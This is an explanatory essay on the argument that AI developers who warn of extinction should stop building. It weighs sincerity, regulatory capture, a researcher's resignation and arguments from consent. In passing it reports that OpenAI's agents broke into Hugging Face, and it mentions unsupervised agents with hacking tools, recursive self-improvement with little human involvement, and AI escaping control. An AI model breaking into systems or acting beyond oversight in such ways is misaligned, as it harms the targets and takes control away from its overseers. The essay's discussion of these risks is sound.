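# The "If You Believe It, Shut It Down" Objection to AI Developers Who Warn of Risk

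## What the objection says and which claims it combines

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, and the people who run several of them say publicly that such systems could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Critics answer, "If you believe it, shut it down." This objection holds that a developer that took its own warnings seriously would stop building, or at least lobby for restraint on all developers. The companies concerned are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until he became Alphabet's chief scientist and chairman, as The New Indian Express reported in September 2026.

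All sides of the dispute use some of the same terms. A frontier model is among the most capable of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text across an enormous body of data; later stages turn it into a usable assistant. Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms humans, and Business Today's *Machine vs. man* notes that none exists yet. Much of the present worry concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build further successors, with little or no human involvement. Full RSI does not exist either, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, credited Claude with over 90% of the contributions to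 its codebase in September 2026. In late November Amodei acknowledged that "we may want limits" on RSI but did not say where they should lie.

### What the developers have said

The text that critics cite most is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as signatories, along with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks. The organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

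The 2023 statement commits its signatories to an order of priorities, not to stopping anything or asking anyone else to stop. Critics have to supply the step from those priorities to "stop building." The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported on the day the statement appeared that Musk and others had signed a letter two months earlier that did seek a pause in AI development. The article's headline also raised the question of whether the new warning was a marketing ploy.

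Some leaders have also estimated the probability of doom, which people in the field call p(doom). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported a range from Amodei in 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* both surveyed such figures in September 2026.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 10–25% | AI destroys humanity | Axios |
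| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Musk | Up to 20%, or 10–30% | Human extinction | Axios; Shendruk |
| Altman | Above 0% | Human extinction | Shendruk |
| Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Axios |

These figures estimate the chances of different events, so they are not directly comparable. Things could go really badly and still leave most people alive. Altman has given no substantive figure, though Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes him describing the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". Staff have given estimates in the same range as their employers. For example, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest.

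None of these numbers is a measurement. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Hinton himself has conceded that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark Harford (2026) quotes approvingly in *The problem with P(doom)*. This is a fair criticism of the warnings as forecasts, but it does little to weaken the objection, which concerns what the speakers believe. People often act on hunches. An engineer who suspected that a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing would not drive a school bus over it while she waited for better data. Axios makes the same point by saying that passengers would not sit quietly if Boeing's head of safety told them that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

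### What "shut it down" could mean

Critics use "shut it down" to mean several different things. A company could close. It could stay open and sell its existing models but train no stronger ones. It could keep training models but release nothing new. Or it could continue all of its business and use its money and reputation to try to get governments to limit every developer, itself included.

Which of these would help depends on the danger. Holding back releases directly addresses the risk that a customer will use a model to design a pathogen. It does very little about recursive self-improvement (RSI), because a system can improve itself inside a laboratory without being released. Stopping frontier training would address the risk of RSI at one company, but its rivals could continue. Closing the company would have the same effect but sacrifice much more, including its safety research.

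Some versions of the objection are narrower. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that current methods can lead to superintelligence at all. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he demands that companies stop work on one kind of system, programs that carry out a language model's suggestions for days with hacking tools, few safety checks and no human watching. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could do this at almost no cost to their projected revenue, though he gives no figures.

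Any such halt can also be unilateral, where one developer stops frontier work whatever its rivals do, or conditional, where a developer promises to stop or slow if its rivals do the same, usually with some means of verification. A person can reject a unilateral halt as pointless and still favour a conditional one, so "they refuse to stop" may describe positions that have little in common.

### The argument in steps

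Written out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. The developer says that the technology it is building has a serious chance of killing a great many people, perhaps everyone.
2. The developer is able to stop its own work, and able to lobby for limits on all developers.
3. Anyone who believed such a warning, and who cared about other people, would do at least one of those two things.
4. The developer does neither.
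5. Therefore the developer does not believe the warning, or does not care enough about other people to act on it.

The reasoning is valid. Let B stand for "the developer believes the warning", C for "the developer cares about other people", S for "the developer stops" and L for "the developer lobbies for limits on everyone". Step 3 is then (B and C) → (S or L). By step 4, S and L are both false, so B and C cannot both be true. But the argument doesn't establish which of them is false. A critic can conclude that the developer doesn't believe the warning only by assuming that it cares about other people, and can conclude that it doesn't care only by assuming that it believes the warning.

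The objection depends mostly on step 3, where the word "would" is ambiguous. Step 3 could be a prediction of how frightened and decent people behave, or an ethical claim about how they ought to behave. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists three reasons why people who fear extinction keep building AI: some think the benefits are worth the risk, some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe from a distance, and some expect a less responsible rival to get there first. Somebody who holds one of these views can believe the warning, care about other people and still train models, so the prediction is false of that person. The ethical claim can still be true, because his reason may be a bad one, in which case he acts wrongly through poor judgement rather than indifference.

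Step 4 is a factual claim, and the relevant facts have changed. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower progress, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed it or its general direction, according to The New Indian Express. The objection, as it stands, does not specify whether such a public call counts as lobbying for binding limits.

### Four conclusions that people run together

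In ordinary use the objection supports more than the cautious either-or of step 5. People draw at least four conclusions from it:

- The speaker does not believe the warning.
- The speaker believes the warning and acts wrongly.
- The speaker's promises about safety deserve no trust.
- The warning itself is false.

An example from the philosopher Scott Aikin's *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008) shows why the claim of falsehood differs from the others. A father who smokes tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive, and the son points at the cigarette. The son could reasonably wonder whether his father really thinks smoking is harmful, whether his father, if he does, deserves blame for smoking in the house, and whether to trust a promise to quit by Christmas. But he would be wrong to conclude that cigarettes are harmless, because their effect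 on the lungs doesn't depend on who gives the warning.

Logicians call this mistake *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It is a form of *ad hominem*, in which someone uses a speaker's faults or circumstances against the speaker's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes tu quoque as rejecting a view or recommendation because the person who offers it does not follow it. The entry also describes circumstantial ad hominem, in which someone dismisses a claim because it serves the speaker's interests. An example is "They say AI is dangerous because it sells AI, so AI is not dangerous."

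The other conclusions escape the charge because they are about the speaker, and a speaker's conduct is evidence about the speaker. Aikin defends this use of hypocrisy if the inconsistency is a settled habit rather than a single lapse, occurs close in time to the advice, and the adviser is in circumstances like those the advice was meant for. A parent who stays up past a child's bedtime is not a hypocrite, because the bedtime was meant for the child. Frontier developers easily meet the first two conditions, since they train models all year and issue warnings while they do it. They would dispute the third. The 2023 signatories asked the world to prioritize reducing the risk, and a developer who thinks careful work at the frontier reduces it can claim to be following that advice.

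Continuing to build AI does not by itself show even that a developer disbelieves its own warnings. Many smokers know exactly what smoking does. Aikin allows for weakness of will, and pressure from investors and rivals can lead a company to act against what its staff believe. The charge of wrongdoing is more serious against a developer than against the father, though, because a smoker bears most of the risk himself, whereas a developer, if the warnings are right, imposes it on everyone else.

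Insincerity can still weaken a warning without refuting it. Someone who fears AI only because chief executives say they fear it would lose that reason on learning that the executives were pretending. But the warning has other sources. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean answer was 18% and the median 10%. However, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that only about a tenth of the people approached replied. Those who worry may have been more likely to answer. Harford cites a lower estimate from a set of AI forecasters, who put the chance of AI killing something like a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Anyone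 who wants to show that the warning is false can argue from evidence like this, which doesn't depend on what Altman or Amodei does next.

### The same words from different critics

In 2024, a Salon writer asked of people who fear the race to build human-level AI but have funded or founded companies in it, "why are they participating in it?" Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* carried nearly the same question in a headline two years later. People who ask this question disagree widely about the danger and want different answers.

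In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, "the only morally-valid response would be to immediately stop" and to try to stop every other laboratory as well. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. He leans towards thinking they don't, and asks them to stop posing as reluctant stewards and behave like makers of ordinary consumer products. He also thinks the warnings are false, but he bases this on his knowledge of computer science rather than on the companies' conduct, so he commits no tu quoque. By September he had changed his view of their motives, and guessed that leaders such as Altman and Amodei hold something close to a religious faith in superintelligence. If so, they are sincere, and the charge against them becomes wrongdoing rather than insincerity.

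Gizmodo's writer mainly expresses distrust, calling the warnings as much "a sales tactic" as an earnest prediction and complaining that executives ask the government to act while they lobby it to leave them alone. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites similar suspicion in an interview that Smartmania describes, telling viewers to be wary of her because a laboratory pays her. The author of Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that AI will kill everyone, but still thinks the sane response is to "call 911", as one would if a man announced that his chemistry experiments might kill the people around him. Whether the man is right, or even whether he is lying, hardly matters to the decision to call.

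Critics who take the danger seriously usually conclude that the developers are doing wrong. Hinton told Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that he saw a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He was glad that Anthropic at least warned people, but he doubted its reason for carrying on. He asked whether one should join such a company in the hope that it gets there first, "or would you just try and slow everything down anyway?" Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, also accepts that the builders are sincere. He thinks that some of them have "talked themselves into continuing to work" by imagining what less conscientious colleagues would do in their absence.

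Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it, rely least on arguments about sincerity. On their book's website, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* addresses the suspicion that executives are creating hype or courting worried lawmakers, then sets it aside: "These questions don’t bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave." Yudkowsky and Soares want the race to build superintelligence stopped whether or not the chief executives involved are sincere.

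## The view that developers do not believe their own warnings

Anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere has to explain why a company would frighten people about its own product. One explanation is advertising, since a machine that might end the world sounds powerful. Another is regulation, since strict rules may cost established companies less than they cost newcomers. Critics often treat these as one explanation, although advertising has to impress customers, investors and recruits, while lobbying for favourable rules has to alarm officials.

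### Danger as advertising

The advertising charge is strongest against Sam Altman. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." His tone softened as the company grew. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy as areas of concern when he addressed Congress in 2023, but not the threat to humanity's existence. That November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a 2024 essay, he named only one drawback of AI, disruption to jobs.

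Writing in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely traced this change in Altman's public statements. One reader replied that Altman seemed to have hyped the risk of extinction to win funding, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that somebody may have done this, and thought OpenAI had gained more from such hype than anyone else. But he guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015, and attributed the later change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, or possibly to a real change of mind. Altman's public statements fit all of these accounts.

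Critics also cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, when Dario Amodei was the company's research director. OpenAI released a small version in February and larger ones over the following months, withholding the full model until November. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing in The Blaze (2026), says that GPT-2 looks primitive today and "didn't destroy civilization." But OpenAI hadn't predicted that it would and, by Czerniawski's own account, was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. At most, the episode suggests that OpenAI overestimated a fairly ordinary harm and got publicity for its caution. It is very weak evidence about whether Amodei believes what he now says about extinction.

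If fear sold AI, the largest sellers would probably use it. Lovely reviewed statements by the heads of the biggest technology companies and found that Musk was the only one then in office who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2014 he had invited Musk to a meeting to ask him to tone down his warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. His reassurance did not prevent Nvidia's value from rising from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

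The comparison is limited because Microsoft and Meta had large businesses to protect from nervous lawmakers, whereas a new laboratory with no revenue might have gained more from attention than it lost from alarm. Lovely's survey is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that fear is good business for AI companies in general than against the idea that it helped OpenAI in its early years.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argues that portraying AI as almost supernatural in its danger makes the public feel powerless, so that people look to the companies for protection. Her criticism doesn't depend on what executives believe, because sincere warnings could have that effect as easily as cynical ones. The public response in September 2026 was not especially helpless, though. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*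 reported that more politicians than ever were discussing AI risk and that campaigners were pressing for a global treaty to pause frontier development.

### Danger as a route to favourable rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Clark had just published an essay describing AI systems as "more akin to something grown than something made" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

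Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left that post, this time against Amodei. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the dispute. The DMV is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences, and Sacks predicted that AI models would queue for approval in the same way while China pressed ahead. In November, Wilcox (2026), also in The Blaze, focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that Anthropic's business depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, and that its warnings cast suspicion on cheaper rivals.

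The charge rests on the fact that a fixed compliance cost burdens a small company more than a large one. If a new law required safety tests costing $5 million a year, Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reached about $65 billion by August 2026, could easily afford them, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank might close. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors." He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue or training costs below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

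An exemption for small companies doesn't settle the matter, because a well-funded challenger could still cross the threshold. According to a September 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times, slower progress at the frontier would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, because its models were already more than good enough for the businesses that provide most of it. A pause might even help the company if it also held back the makers of open models, who had been winning customers with lower prices. The critics can therefore point to a plausible commercial benefit, although the text of Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence of who would bear the costs than Sacks's or Amodei's description of it.

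They have not shown that Anthropic invented the danger to get that benefit. The owner of a company that makes fire doors profits from strict building codes and may still be afraid of fires. Sacks himself wrote in August that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," which credits Amodei with sincerely believing at least that the technology is powerful. Albergotti, who edits Semafor's technology coverage, concluded from years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

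### Fears older than the companies

In testimony to Canadian legislators published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that extinction warnings are a public-relations stunt "demonstrably false," because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Krueger did allow that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and that some of them want "to make tons of money."

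The founders heard these arguments before they had products. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that doing so seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his plan to keep making AI systems larger. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. The next month he joked that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world," though there would be great companies in the meantime.

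This correspondence is useful because Altman wrote it in private and had no chatbot to promote. But he did have a motive to agree with Musk, who was rich, already feared AI and was about to become one of OpenAI's main backers. The February blog post is less affected by this motive because Altman addressed it to the public. Together these sources make it hard to argue that the companies invented the fear to sell chatbots. They do not show whether each founder still feels it after a decade of commercial success. On that question, Lovely quotes an unnamed employee of one of the companies, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found that the concern was "usually" genuine.

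### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure the companies were under.

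Coxon also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that the people developing the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as adding that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings are milder than their actual views.

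*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Yeniçağ's Turkish version of the thread, includes his post on why such people keep building. He said many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, but believed they had to do the work themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. He hoped American laboratories would agree to slow down together, and thought such agreements had become more likely after the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." In his last post he urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

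Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend. Two other researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune, as cited in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The post describes both as Anthropic researchers, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a research organisation. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him."

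Hubinger's reply is difficult to read as advertising. The phrase "could kill all humans" might impress a buyer with the product's power, but admitting that the company does not know how to control a future version does not help sell it and gives investors a reason to hesitate.

Coxon also gave up shares by leaving. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares vest, or become the employee's to keep, only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Someone who thought the danger was invented would probably have waited the two months, which makes his departure a costly signal, an act that someone without the belief would find too expensive. How much he gave up is unclear, and he still holds shares in OpenAI. The kind of ban he proposed would presumably lower their value, so it runs against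 his remaining financial interest. He did gain fame, and Czerniawski argues that alarm about AI has become a route to celebrity and political influence.

Others had left over similar fears. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions on its own, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Mills notes that most people who left earlier had worked for years and presumably had vested shares, so their departures are weaker evidence of financial sacrifice.

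Some critics questioned Coxon's expertise. Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*. Coxon had worked on pretraining rather than safety, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His expertise matters for his forecast, but much less for his report that colleagues are frightened, which he could make just from listening to them.

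On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon as his posts spread. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account, gives the details. Pirate Wires had obtained an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview, and two people with direct knowledge confirmed the arrangement. The firm had reportedly also booked interviews for Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement. It represents Yudkowsky and works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares heads. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon on the day of the email whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out," Coxon replied, "Not at all."

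RedState, Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* and Wilcox all repeat this report without confirming it. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires. If the report is accurate, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading. The email would not contradict his narrower statement to the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, because it dates from the day after. The advance booking of Soares would be harder to reconcile with that statement, because it suggests that the firm knew about the announcement beforehand.

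Coxon has also said that he revised the thread with a friend, asked about ten people to share it, and took advice from people in AI safety after deciding on his own to leave. A Wall Street Journal story quoting him appeared 18 minutes before the thread. Some of the publicity was therefore organised, but it remains uncertain how much of it the firm arranged, and when.

People can believe a warning and still organise publicity for it. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls the resignation part of a well-orchestrated campaign by an ideological network, but says Coxon's fear of doom "seems heartfelt." Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, while at school. A link to DEY. would not help to show that the warnings were advertisements for Anthropic, because Yudkowsky and Soares want all the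 companies to stop.

### Warnings before a share sale

Amodei's call for slower progress appeared on 12 September, when investors believed Anthropic was about to announce its initial public offering. The Hindustan Times analysis said the company was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. After the November listing valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, Wilcox called the contrast between Amodei's talk of doom and the company's drive to build and sell frontier models "staggering" hypocrisy.

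Timing alone is weak evidence. Anthropic had already raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and Amodei has warned about AI for years, so many of his warnings were bound to fall near some financial event. A better test would be whether he warned more often before fundraising than between rounds, but the critics do not offer that comparison.

A company selling shares has a legal reason to describe dangers, apart from any wish to attract buyers. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that disclosing risks limits liability for securities fraud, so the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus could reflect a lawyer's caution, whatever its executives believed. But public statements beyond the required disclosures can be expensive. They might lead underwriters to lower the valuation or postpone the sale, and Sacks has spoken of the "mother of all product-liability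 lawsuits" if the warnings come true. The listing fell short of the reported target, though nothing shows that the warnings were the cause.

In a Fortune interview on 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares that year because, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public." This is weak evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising. If frightening talk reliably raised the price of AI shares, it would have been a good time for OpenAI to sell them.

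The remark is weak evidence of his own beliefs. OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready until the following year, so he may have given up nothing, and Hindustan Times took the comment as a dig at Anthropic. "Ill-advised" could also refer to nervous investors or uncertain regulation rather than to danger from the technology. If OpenAI had been ready to sell shares and had lost something substantial by withdrawing, the decision would have been stronger evidence of his priorities, but it still would have delayed only a share sale, not the building of AI.

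## The view that developers believe the warnings and are wrong to build

Critics who accept that the developers mean what they say can accuse them of something worse than dishonesty. If a company expects a real chance of mass death and builds anyway, it is knowingly gambling with other people's lives. Two Anthropic researchers supplied much of the material for this charge in posts after Jacob Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Newport, who quotes both posts, says the researchers also "declared that they have no interest in stopping." The posts he quotes contain no such declaration, but the moral charge requires only that Anthropic kept building, which it did.

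### Risk imposed without consent

The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, from September 2026, states the conclusion of the moral argument. The argument starts with a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The people who would die include billions who own no shares in the company, may never use its products and have not agreed to the risk. The argument holds that exposing people to a large chance of death without their agreement is wrong, so the developer should not build. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance that everyone dies comes to 800 million expected deaths. Current Affairs thinks AI threatens many kinds of catastrophe, not necessarily extinction, and also objects to private companies having so much power over the future.

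Other dangerous industries accept far less risk. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, adding that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. Even the low end of his range is 10,000 times the limit for bridges, and for a far worse event. If a bridge had a 10 to 25% chance of killing even one person, Soares and Yudkowsky write, engineers would consider it "closer to a homicide than to normal engineering practice." Aviation is stricter still, with designers of large aircraft expected under American guidance to keep the chance of any failure that would cause a crash to roughly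 one in a billion per flight hour.

Soares and Yudkowsky think the situation is worse because Amodei's figure is only a guess. They argue that a guess could as easily be too low as too high, and that a field that cannot calculate its risks is less justified in taking them.

The comparison with medicine is less straightforward, because drug regulators approve some treatments that kill patients. Doctors offer bone-marrow transplants to people with leukaemia even though the procedure can be fatal. But the patient is likely to die without treatment, stands to gain personally, and can refuse. A farmer in Malawi bears the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, for a much smaller share of the profits, and has not been asked to consent. Developers reply that AI may cure the diseases that kill farmers' children. Perhaps it will, but drug companies have to run trials even when the disease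 is severe.

Tristan Harris, president of the Center for Humane Technology, argues mainly from consent. In a podcast quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), he said that leaders of the top laboratories privately believe in an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take the bet. "Did they ask us?" he said. "Did they ask eight billion people?" Harris doesn't name the leaders, and the figures are his report of what they believe. Karen Hao, a journalist who covers the industry, makes a similar complaint without relying on any probability. She told Baggs and Goodall, in *The chilling truth about the AI industry*, that the companies make decisions affecting more people than most national leaders do, yet the public can't elect their bosses or remove them for doing badly.

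Nobody could get the consent of all eight billion people, and people routinely impose risks on one another without asking, as drivers impose small risks on pedestrians. To separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people have a right not to have others put them at risk, but that this right gives way when the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving passes this test because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and delivery vans, most of them also drive or ride in cars, and elected governments set the speed limits. Frontier AI fails it on the developers' own figures, mainly because no comparable public body has set a limit.

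This makes the lack of consent a better argument for requiring public authorisation than for closing the companies. A developer that got permission from a legislature would partly answer Harris and Hao's objection, at least in that country, but not that of Soares and Yudkowsky, who think superintelligence would kill everyone even if a legislature had approved it.

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Truthdig essay about calling 911, puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. In one of the essay's examples, the police confiscate the equipment of a chemist who lives in an apartment building, even though his experiment might help cure cancer. In another, a driver tells his passenger that he has attached a bomb to the car and that it might go off at the next pothole. Torres says she should shout at him to stop. Torres demands that the companies either show "right now" that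 their systems are completely safe or stop building them.

No regulator requires complete safety of anything, so that demand is too strong, though a weaker one would serve Torres nearly as well. A larger problem is that both stories rest on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. Once the police take the chemist's flasks, the building is safe. If six other tenants were running the same experiment, confiscating his equipment would still be justified, but his neighbours would be only a little safer. If he were also the only tenant with a fire extinguisher, they might want him to stay. Developers and their moral critics mostly disagree about which of these buildings the world resembles.

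Soares and Yudkowsky also try to explain, largely without appealing to villainy, how decent people could come to build technology they believe is dangerous. They compare AI researchers with anaesthetists, who from the 1950s accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 encounters for more than two decades, until simple monitoring standards reduced the rate a hundredfold. The anaesthetists had plenty of studies of the problem but had grown used to it. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the pair also guess that some executives accept the arguments in the abstract without picturing their friends' children dead. If so, the distinction between believing and not believing the warnings is less clear than the objection assumes. This hardly excuses the executives, because someone who says that his work may kill everyone has a duty to think about what that would mean.

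### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, an attack on the company. The same non-profit had published the 2023 extinction warning that Amodei signed. The new statement, as quoted in The National, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might put too much power in a few hands and escape human control, yet "races to build it first." ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) gives another passage in Spanish, which accuses the company of using an image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that benefit only itself. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the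 name of the greater good."

At least 80 people signed, including Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI; the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow; the psychologist Steven Pinker; and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The unusually full list in Exame (2026) also includes people who want opposite things from AI policy. Soares signed, as did Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns to slow AI down. So did Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos is one of the best-known accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible), and George Hotz, a technology founder with similar views.

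Verdon and Soares could not both have signed a demand for a halt, and the statement neither contains one nor asks investors to do anything specific. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members disagree about almost everything but see the same contradiction between what Anthropic says about safety and its race for more powerful systems. An accelerationist can object to that contradiction while thinking the warnings are nonsense. The statement is therefore a charge about one company's conduct, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many experts think building frontier AI is wrong.

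Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. There may also have been pressure not to sign. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed privately but would not sign for fear of damaging their relationships or funding. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert declined to sign because he found the wording too strong.

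Tegmark went further than the text he had signed. He told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of extinction while "in private, they are pedal to the metal" on recursive self-improvement and boast to prospective investors that it gives them a competitive advantage. But at least part of that boast was public, since, according to Mint, Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The filing weakens his accusation of secrecy but doesn't answer his accusation of recklessness.

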